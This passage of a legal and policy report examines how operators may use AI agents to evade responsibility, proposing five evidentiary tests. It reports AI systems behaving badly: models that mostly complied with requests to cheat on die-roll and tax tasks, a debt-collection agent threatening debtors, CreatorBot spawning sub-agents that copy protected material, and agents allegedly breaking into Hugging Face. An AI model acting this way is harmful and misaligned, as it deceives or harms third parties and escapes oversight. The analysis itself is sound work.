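The researchers also tried to stop the models from cheating. They gave GPT-4, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 each 55 requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. Without an added warning, Llama complied with 79% and the others with 98%.

They then added one of three messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. The second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third forbade the model to misreport rolls under any circumstances. Each message went either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the user's request.

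GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's request. In the tax game, which used 76 requests, the models were somewhat less willing to cheat from the start. All three messages made every model except Llama mostly honest when they were placed in the user's request, and the ban again worked best.

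Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because a developer cannot write a separate ban for every kind of wrong, and a user who wants to cheat will not add one. This is much less of a problem for an operator such as the debt collector, which uses its agent for a single job and knows which threats the law forbids. It can attach a ban to every request its staff send and use its trials to check whether the ban works.

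Companies have since replaced all four models, so the percentages are weak evidence of what an agent would do today. The finding about people is likely to hold for longer, because it concerns how they behave when they can ask for a result without saying how to get it.

### Picking someone who will do it

An operator can also get a wrong done by choosing a delegate likely to do it, without giving any improper instruction. In an additional experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

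Something similar happens when people delegate to other people. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly decided how much money to share with someone, or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. People tended to hire the agents who gave away the least. An employer doesn't have to ask an agent to be mean, because he can keep rehiring the ones who are. The debt collector does the same if it tries three AI agents and buys the one that recovers the most money, having seen how it does so.

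One weakness of these experiments is that the stakes were small. Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls, and the researchers bore the loss. People might take more care if they could lose their job for lying, or they might lie more if they could earn a fortune. Köbis and colleagues point out that the die-roll task predicts some real misconduct, including fare-dodging and deceptive selling. The harm seemed much worse in an older experiment. In 1974 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that when an authority figure told people to give someone electric shocks, they were even more likely to comply if another person administered the shocks.

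Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found this effect in a game where group members must together pay enough into a common fund to avoid a likely loss for everyone. Even a selfish player in that game has a reason to choose a generous agent, because he may lose his own money if the fund falls short. The debt collector has no such reason, because the debtor bears the harm and the firm keeps the fee.

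### Blame when the intermediary is a person

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let people choose a fair or an unfair division of money, or hand the choice to someone else. Other participants could then pay to punish them. Delegating shifted the punishment, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair divisions. People who acted selfishly through such an intermediary still got less punishment and kept more money than people who acted directly. The intermediary got more punishment than if the first person had made the choice. This did not happen when the intermediary could only start a random draw. People seem to blame an intermediary who has a choice, even when every option is unfair.

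Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, tested when people notice that a company is causing harm through another party. Participants read about a drug company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In one version, the company raised the price to $9. In the other, it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. On a scale where 10 was very unethical, people who read only the first version gave the company 6.85, and people who read only the second gave it 5.05, although patients paid more in the second. People who read both versions thought selling the rights was worse. The same reversal occurred in stories about toxic land and a polluting power station.

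One could defend the milder judgment by saying that the company might not have known what the buyer would do. So the researchers kept the final price at $9 in every version and told some readers that the company knew about the increase in advance. Others read that it had paid the smaller company to sell the drug at that price under contract. The 518 participants, who each read one version, gave these average scores:

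| What the company did | How unethical (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 |
| Sold the rights | 5.85 |
| Sold the rights, knowing the price would rise | 6.35 |
| Paid another company to charge the higher price | 6.62 |

The last company got a milder score than the first, even though it had arranged everything. In a smaller experiment, 43 people read all four versions. They judged the two companies that knew about the increase almost exactly like the one that raised the price itself, and were more lenient only towards the company that might not have known. On reflection, people judged the companies by their knowledge and control, which is roughly what the law considers too.

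Paharia and colleagues suspect that people who see only one version treat blame as a fixed amount and give some of it to the second company. This mistake, which Zimmerman complained of, may be common in court, since jurors usually hear about one defendant and have no matching case in which the defendant did the harm directly. But they do hear lawyers argue about motive, which affects blame. In another experiment, readers judged the drug company more harshly if they had first considered whether it sold the rights to avoid bad publicity.

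An attempt to shift blame can also backfire. *Shifting Blame* (Garofalo and colleagues) reports an experiment in which either the person who had decided the amount or a spokesperson told people how much money they would get. When there was room to shift blame, people punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair decision. Spokespersons tended to express regret instead of explaining why the decision was necessary, and people seem to have taken this as an attempt to avoid blame. A firm whose chatbot expresses regret over a debtor's situation may get the same reaction.

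### Blame when the intermediary is a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine deflects blame better than delegating to a person. In a laboratory at a German university, 149 participants solved ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether a stranger's pay would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers matched the algorithm's error rate to the participants' so that neither kind of delegate was more reliable.

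Participants could raise or cut the pay of whoever had made this choice for them by up to €4, and they decided in advance what to do in each case. In the machine group, they added €0.85 on average if the person had relied on his own work and it failed, and €1.30 if he had relied on the algorithm and it failed. In the human group, they added €0.73 for the person's own failure and €0.83 for a delegate's, a difference that could easily be chance. Delegating to a person therefore did not clearly reduce blame in this experiment, unlike in Bartling and Fischbacher's, perhaps because the harm came from an honest mistake rather than a selfish choice.

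The evidence that delegating to a machine reduced the blame is fairly weak. The €0.45 difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Feier and colleagues also compared delegating with not delegating separately in each group, and a result significant in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. They say others need to repeat the experiment in other settings.

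Other findings point in different directions. In one group of studies, people blamed a human who monitored an AI system less than a human who worked without one, the reverse of what Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would suggest. Strobel and Kirchkamp had people share a decision about money with either a machine or another person, and found no significant difference in how responsible or guilty the participants felt.

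Participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment did not seem to expect more leniency for delegating to a machine, if such leniency exists. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, and this difference may also be due to chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. That is a good reason to delegate, so the experiment is a better guide to how people judge a careful operator whose system fails than one who wanted the harm. Participants also could not demand documents or call witnesses, as a debtor's lawyer could.

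### What follows for the four views

The dial experiments fit the view that the operator is the perpetrator, because the programs did only what people had set them to do, so all of the extra cheating came from people. The compliance figures also support this view. East Germany's leaders were perpetrators partly because they could rely on guards to fire, and a person who wanted a false tax return could rely on GPT-4 more than on another person. People judged indirect harm more leniently, which fits the view less well, but this difference mostly disappeared when they could compare the cases and knew what the company knew.

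These experiments give less support to the idea of a responsibility gap. People who turned the dial towards profit had both foresight and control. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, the person who delegated could not know which answer would be wrong, but that was equally true with a human delegate. If participants were more lenient when the delegate was an algorithm, it cannot have been because the person delegating had less control. Feier and colleagues do cite a different gap, Danaher's *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm and can find nobody who deserves it. After the death in Tempe, some people in Arizona attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers. This shows that people can direct their anger at the wrong targets, but not that nobody deserved it.

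The idea of agency laundering gains the most support. Rubel and colleagues say it works by hiding the operator's role, and people were less lenient when Paharia and colleagues revealed that role or raised the question of motive. Garofalo and colleagues' result suggests that an operator may be worse off if people see what it is trying to do.

The results give mixed support for holding the AI system responsible as a separate party. People who refuse an improper order, or only partly obey it, protect others from their employers. GPT-4 provided much less of this protection. This supports requiring AI agents to refuse such orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, and the guardrail tests suggest that the duty should specify the forbidden act. But Oexl and Grossman found that an intermediary with no meaningful choice still drew punishment away from the person who had set up the choice. Jurors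 might likewise be more lenient toward the firm that gave an AI agent its target if the law treated the agent as having broken its own duty.

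## Tests for deployment meant to evade responsibility

A deployment is evasive if the operator uses an AI system at least partly to avoid answering for a harm it expects the system to cause. An operator that never expected the harm, or never tried to avoid answering for it, may have been careless or even criminal, but its deployment was not evasive. Operators are unlikely to write this motive down, so other people have to infer it from what the operator did.

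Five tests can help to tell evasive deployment from honest delegation:

- **Replacement:** Would the operator be liable if an informed employee had done the same thing?
- **Purpose:** Would the deployment still make sense without its liability advantage?
- **Foresight:** What did trials and complaints show, and did the operator choose not to look?
- **Control and benefit:** Who set the goal, who could stop the system, and who took the gain?
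- **Account:** Can the operator produce reasons and records, and what did it change after the first harm?

The account test comes from Rubel and colleagues. The foresight test combines one of their points with work by Mukherjee and Chang, and the purpose test adapts a rule of American tax law. The replacement test and the control-and-benefit test are new in this report, though judges have reasoned in similar ways.

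### Replacement

One test compares the AI system with a human employee who did the same thing, knowing everything in the system's records. If the operator would have been liable for the employee's conduct but is not liable for the system's, using the system has given it a legal advantage. If it would be liable either way, it has gained no legal advantage.

The test must assume that the imaginary employee knows what the system has recorded, because a system may hold information that nobody at the company has seen. In the 2023 Cruise accident, the car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian before the car hit her. A human driver who saw the collision and then pulled over without looking under the car would have been careless at the very least. The absence of a human driver therefore does not help Cruise under this test.

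Two American rulings that Mukherjee and Chang discuss rest on much the same idea. In *Mobley*, which concerned Workday's hiring software, the judge warned that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" might gut the law against discrimination. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* (2023), people who paid rent with government vouchers said that a tenant-screening program marked them down for poor credit and ignored the guaranteed income from their vouchers. They argued that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants most. The court let the claim proceed and said that a housing provider cannot use an intermediary to discriminate on its behalf.

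The result of the replacement test depends on the legal claim. Replacing an employee with an agent helps the debt collector much more against a charge of fraud than against a civil claim. But the firm that tested its agent carefully gets the same advantage without seeking it. The test shows what an operator could gain from using a machine, and other evidence has to show whether the operator used one for that reason.

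### Purpose

Tax lawyers have long dealt with arrangements that make sense only because of their legal effects. Evelyn Gregory, for example, wanted to sell shares that her company owned. If the company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. So she set up a second company, had the shares moved into it, dissolved it within a few days, took the shares and sold them. The second company did no other business. Every step followed the wording of a statute that taxed corporate reorganisations more lightly.

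In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered whether what the taxpayer did, leaving her tax motive aside, was a reorganisation of the kind the statute was meant to cover, and held that it was not. The Court wrote that a taxpayer's right to reduce her taxes by lawful means "cannot be doubted", and that it would have ignored her motive if the reorganisation had been real.

Congress put the resulting doctrine into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it. Federal income tax effects do not count toward either condition. A taxpayer who points to expected profit must also show that it is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit.

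The purpose test adapts a test from tax law, replacing tax with liability. A deployment passes if, apart from any effect on who answers for harm, it meaningfully changes the operator's work and the operator has a substantial reason for it. Suppose an agent saves a debt collector $20,000 a year in wages and $2 million a year in awards to debtors. The savings on wages alone would hardly explain why the firm bought the agent.

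The firm may reply that the agent also recovers more money than its staff did. This should not help if the extra money comes from threats, because the firm can profit from threats only as long as it does not have to pay damages for them. The purpose test therefore has to leave out income from the harm as well as the damages the operator avoids, or more profitable wrongs would pass it more easily.

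Tax law is also useful for judging arrangements with many parts, because the Code defines a "transaction" to include a series of transactions. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the economic substance doctrine to Project Soy, a series of steps in which the telecommunications company Liberty Global restructured itself and sold a subsidiary. The company lost a $2.4 billion deduction and received a 40% penalty, according to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the judges considered the project as a whole, even though some of its steps may have been basic business transactions. A debt collector might similarly buy an AI agent, shorten the time it keeps recordings, send complaints to an outside company and move the agent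 into a subsidiary. Many honest firms do one of these things, but a firm that does all four within a month of its first bad trial should have to explain why it combined them.

### Where the tax analogy fails

A tax authority can disregard a sham transaction and collect the tax that would have been due without it, but a court can't undo a phone call that has already frightened someone. At most, a court could disregard the excuse the operator hoped to create and treat the call as though an employee had made it.

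Reducing liability can also be an admirable aim. A hospital may buy a system that calculates drug doses because it expects fewer mistakes and therefore fewer lawsuits. It wants to avoid liability by avoiding harm, and the law of negligence exists partly to encourage this. A reduction in liability should count against an operator only if it would remain even if the system did as much harm as the practice it replaced.

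A more serious difficulty is that most AI systems do real work. Gregory's second company did nothing except pass on her shares, whereas an AI collection agent collects debts and saves wages. If we ask only whether the deployment as a whole makes sense, almost every operator will pass, including one that chose its agent partly for the excuse it would provide. We should also ask whether each important choice makes sense. For example, a firm saves money by using an agent to send reminders, but not by hiding complaints from the person it hired to test the agent.

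The tax doctrine is also vague. The Tenth Circuit held that it is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to use the Code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. In August the court refused to rehear the case, *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026). Judge Eid, who dissented with the support of two colleagues, thought this standard left too much to courts and the government. Eid would first have asked whether earlier courts had applied the doctrine to this kind of transaction, as the Tax Court did in a 2025 case. There are hardly any earlier AI cases to consult. The evasion principle in company law is narrower, since it covers only existing duties, but it would therefore miss an operator who plans ahead. The purpose test thus seems suitable for deciding which explanation to believe or how large a civil penalty should be, but too vague to define a crime.

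### Foresight

An operator fails the foresight test if it foresaw the harm or, as in wilful blindness, deliberately avoided learning of it. Rubel and colleagues go a little further, holding that a person has access to a fact if she could have found it out under reasonable conditions. On their view, a company's moral responsibility depends partly on how easily it could have discovered the problem. Carelessness is therefore relevant to blame, but it does not necessarily show that the operator meant to evade responsibility. Evidence that the operator suspected a problem and then stopped looking is a much stronger sign of that intent.

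Mukherjee and Chang add that an AI system may itself produce evidence of what its operator could have known. Some systems score the risk of their own outputs or record a warning before they act. American courts have treated companies' internal risk assessments as similar evidence. In a Ford Pinto case, for example, the company's own cost-benefit analyses helped to show that it knew the car's fuel system was dangerous. If the collection agent's log contains a warning that a message is probably unlawful, the firm will find it hard to claim that nobody could have known.

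They would also count what a model has learned from its training data, which they call embedded knowledge. This seems too broad. If a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data describes nearly every wrong people commit, so an operator could never call any harm unforeseeable. A warning about a particular call, recorded before the agent made it, is far better evidence.

The date of a warning affects what it can show about an operator's knowledge. Chicago police arrested a man named Williams based on an alert from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunshots. He spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. In August 2021 the city's inspector general reported that only 9.1% of police responses to alerts had produced documented evidence of a gun offence. The company disputes the finding, and some gunfire leaves no trace. Mukherjee and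 Chang use the report to argue that the company and the city had reason to know that the alerts were unreliable. But the report came out after prosecutors had dropped the case, so it cannot show what the city knew when police arrested Williams. It is much better evidence of what the city knew during the roughly three years it kept using the system afterwards.

### Control and benefit

Under American copyright law, an online service can lose its protection against copyright claims if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), an appeals court said that such control requires "something more" than being able to remove material. Being able to switch off an AI system is similarly weak evidence of control over it. The evidence is much stronger if a firm sets the system's target, sees its results every week and can change its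 instructions.

Who benefits from a deployment helps to show whose project it was. The developer of an AI debt-collection agent can update it, and the firm using it can redirect it, so both have some control. But the firm earns more whenever a frightened debtor pays, while the developer may get the same monthly fee whatever the agent says. If the developer took a percentage of the money recovered, it would be harder to treat the developer as a mere supplier.

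Under this test, an operator could benefit from giving up control. A firm might sign a contract under which only the developer can stop the agent, then say it was powerless to act. The test therefore counts any control the operator gave up after it had reason to expect harm. An operator may also have less control than it has on paper, since an employee who watches hundreds of calls at once controls very little.

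### Account

The two department chairs in Rubel and colleagues' example differed mainly in whether they could honestly explain why they appointed a committee. An operator can likewise honestly explain its own decisions without knowing why a model produced particular words. Rubel and colleagues do not settle whether a company can be morally responsible as a group or only through its members, but they think people can launder their agency either way. In practice, somebody at the firm has to answer for the decision, and it should be somebody who had a say in it.

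The operator's response to the first harm is often the best evidence of whether it deployed the system to evade responsibility. A firm may be truthfully surprised the first time its agent threatens someone, but it cannot claim surprise at a second threat if it left the agent's target and instructions unchanged.

Repairs are harder to interpret. Rubel and colleagues say that Facebook's promise to fix its advertising categories showed that the problem was within its control. The promise is evidence of control, but Facebook might not have known earlier that the categories needed fixing. American federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, partly because this would discourage companies from making repairs. They may admit a repair as evidence of control if the defendant denies having control. The account test should follow the same policy, so that prompt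 repairs count in an operator's favor and a failure to make them counts against it.

### Mapping the evidence

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method, which they call *Operational Agency*, for organising the facts that the tests require. They examine three characteristics of an AI system for evidence about the people who made and used it. They do not think that the system itself has intentions or deserves blame.

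*Goal-directedness* is what the system was built or told to pursue, and it stands in for intent. *Predictive processing* is the system's ability to estimate what will happen, and it stands in for foresight. *Safety architecture* means the system's safeguards, which serve as evidence of whether somebody took reasonable care. To judge the safeguards they use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

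*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. The system's own risk estimates can help to supply *P*, which courts otherwise have to guess.

They then draw a graph of the people, organisations and AI agents involved, with arrows showing how one affected another. Each arrow has a type, such as a design choice or a command, and a weight. The weight is heavy, moderate or light, depending on how much that link mattered to the harm, judged by the three characteristics. Blame passes through the AI agents to the people and organisations behind them.

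Mukherjee and Chang give the example of CreatorBot, which receives a request for a market report and creates ScraperBots that copy protected material. Their graph includes a developer, a user and the two kinds of agent. Suppose documents show that the developer rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly and gave legal checks a lower priority. The developer's testers had reported that CreatorBot kept choosing infringement as the most efficient method, and the developer's logs contained warnings that it had overridden. Its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although a better filter was available. On these facts, Mukherjee and Chang give the edge from developer to CreatorBot a heavy weight.

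The weight of the user's edge depends on what the user asked for and knew. It is light if the user innocently asked for a report on renewable energy, particularly if the software never showed that it was creating other agents. It is heavy if the user knew what CreatorBot could do and told it to get around the access restrictions on a competitor's site. In that case the developer's edge is heavy too, so the user's guilt does not automatically clear the developer. The edge from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots shows how the harm happened, but it does not by itself make anyone blameworthy.

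For the debt collector that expected threats, the graph would have a heavy edge from the firm to the agent, because the firm set the target after seeing what the agent did to meet it. The developer's edge might be light if it had sold a general-purpose agent with sensible safeguards. The method needs adjusting here, because the developer may have trained the agent mainly to be helpful, and the goal that led to the threats came later, from the firm. An operator's instructions and targets are usually better evidence of its intent than anything in the agent's original design.

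The weights are judgments, and two experts could disagree about them after reading the same documents. The method also leaves factual causation and the amount of damage for the court to decide separately. Most importantly for evasion, it has no step for asking why the operator used an AI system. The purpose test is therefore needed for cases where a firm chose a well-built agent with a clear purpose but used it to replace an employee who was about to report the threats.

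### Six cases

The table applies the tests to the four versions of the debt-collector case and to two other cases. One involves an invented charity that uses an agent to advise tenants, checks a sample of the agent's answers each week and corrects mistakes. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. California's allegations about the break-in remain unproved. The replacement column assumes an employee who acted knowingly.

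| Case | Replacement: liable for an employee? | Purpose | Foresight | Control and benefit | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats ordered | Yes | Unclear: the agent may just be cheaper | Threats intended | Firm had both | Poor unless it admits the order |
| Threats expected | Yes | Fails if the agent pays only because of threats | Seen in trials | Firm had both | Poor if it claims surprise |
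| Transcripts unread | Yes | Agent may pass, but not reading fails | Suspected and avoided | Firm had both | No good reason for not reading |
| Threats unforeseen | Yes | Passes | Careful tests found none | Firm had both | Good if it shows its tests and changes |
| Tenants' charity | Probably | Passes | Some errors expected and checked for | Charity had control; tenants benefit | Good |
| Hugging Face break-in | Unclear: the break-in may not have served the company | Passes | Disputed | OpenAI ran the test but did not profit from the break-in | Published reports and new safeguards; the state wants more |

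The firm that ordered the threats is the guiltiest operator in the table, but it was not clearly trying to evade responsibility. If it would have given its staff the same order, it used the agent only as a cheaper way to do wrong. If it chose the agent because an employee might have refused or testified, it was evading responsibility. By contrast, the firm that left its transcripts unread may have had an excellent reason to buy the agent, and its evasion began only when the complaints arrived.

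The unforeseen version fails none of the tests, although the firm may still have to pay. OpenAI's case is less clear. Companies have good reason to test what their models can do, and nobody has shown that OpenAI used agents to have something to blame. If the state proves that the company ignored signs of earlier escapes, it would have strong evidence of carelessness, but it would need more to prove evasion.

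### What missing logs show

Investigators often have to start from one suspicious fact, such as missing logs. How much this should raise their suspicion depends on how often honest operators also lack logs.

Suppose that 10% of deployments are evasive. Operators switch logging off in 60% of the evasive deployments and in 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 deployments, 100 are evasive, and 60 of these have no logs. The other 900 are honest, and 45 of these have no logs. So 60 of the 105 deployments without logs are evasive:

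(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 0.57.

The missing logs raise the probability of evasion from 10% to about 57%. That would justify demanding an explanation but not convicting the operator, since 45 of the 105 operators with missing logs did nothing evasive.

The answer also depends on what share of deployments are evasive, which nobody knows. If the share were only 1%, the same missing logs would raise the probability of evasion to about 11%. If it were 10%, as originally assumed, but honest operators switched logging off in 30% of cases, perhaps because customers disliked being recorded, the probability would rise only to about 18%. An investigator should therefore find out what is normal in the industry before treating missing logs as a sign of evasion. The timing may be stronger evidence, because few honest operators switch logging off the day after a complaint.

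### Accusing honest operators

Many operators have mixed motives. A manager might recommend an AI agent because it will save $3 million in wages, and add that it should also reduce lawsuits. If the firm would have bought the same agent, with the same settings, without that second reason, the hope of avoiding liability made no difference to what happened.

American law on employment discrimination offers one way to handle mixed motives. An employee can win by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if there were others. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can still rule against it but cannot award damages. Under a similar rule for AI, a court could rule against any operator who meant to evade responsibility, but impose the heavier penalties only on those whose motive changed what they did. The victim's ordinary claim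 for compensation should not depend on the operator's motive.

The tests can also misjudge people who honestly don't know what their AI system did. In Arbel and colleagues' example of the home internet connection that used a defence contractor's network, an AI assistant offered to show the householder the technical details of the plan. The householder declined, as most people do, and had no reason to suspect a crime. Yet the foresight and account tests would seem to count against the householder, who chose not to look and cannot explain what happened.

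A small business that rents an agent may not be able to see the full logs, because the developer may not allow it. The business can still say what it asked for, what it was told about the risks, and what it did when a customer complained. Investigators should expect no more than that from a small business. A large firm deserves less sympathy if it could have negotiated for access but preferred not to have it.

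### Missing evasive ones

Evasive operators will also learn to pass the test. Once they know that missing logs look suspicious, they will keep their logs and find other ways to avoid knowing what is in them. If they switched logging off in 10% of their deployments, then in the invented example 10 of the 55 deployments without logs would be evasive, or about 18%. The operators of the other 90 evasive deployments would have complete logs to show a court.

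A firm can also prepare other evidence by commissioning a business case that never mentions liability, testing its agent only on polite debtors, and having an employee approve each batch of calls without reading it. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that following a recognised safety standard should create a strong presumption that a developer acted reasonably, but they also cite a warning against relying on this too much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

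Some evidence is more expensive to fake. A firm that lowers its recovery target after a threat gives up income, which a firm that depended on threats would be reluctant to do. Comparing parts of the same business can also help. If a company keeps every recording of its sales calls, which protect it in disputes with customers, but deletes its collection calls after a day, it cannot plausibly claim that storage is too expensive. Unannounced audits would catch some of the operators these tests miss. No set of tests will catch an operator whose records contain nothing incriminating and who tells nobody what he hopes the agent will do.

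### The records the tests need

For the purpose test, an operator should keep the business case it prepared before deployment, including the alternatives it rejected and any estimate of its legal exposure. Some of the most revealing documents may be letters from its lawyers, which American courts normally cannot see unless the client was using the advice to commit a crime or fraud. So investigators will often have to rely on budgets, contracts and messages between managers.

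Applying the foresight test requires all the trial results, including the bad ones, and every complaint, with its date and the name of whoever received it. The important records for judging control are the agent's instructions and targets, each change to them, and who made it. The records should also show who could stop the agent, how many conversations that person was watching, and how the operator and the developer were paid.

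The agent's own logs should record what it did, any warning it produced, every other agent it created or instructed, and the person or company it was acting for. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human being *thin identity* and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Without it, an operator may be able to deny that the agent was its own. A separate record should show any change to the logging itself, because otherwise switching off the logs would also remove the evidence that someone had done so.

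Firms have to keep these records long enough for them to be useful. A debtor has a year to sue under the US Act, so if a firm deletes everything after a month, the records may be gone by the time she finds a lawyer. Longer storage puts debtors' privacy at risk, since the transcripts contain details of their illnesses, divorces and bank balances. A firm could limit who may read the transcripts and delete them when the time for claims has passed.

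Mukherjee and Chang want legislatures to require such records for high-risk systems, and courts to use independent experts and protect trade secrets when examining the records. Tax law also suggests an incentive for disclosure. According to Bloomberg Tax's *The Economic Substance Doctrine*, the penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20%, but it rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. A regulator could similarly double the fine for an operator that hid its agent's first threat, so that a firm that has just discovered one has a reason to report it.
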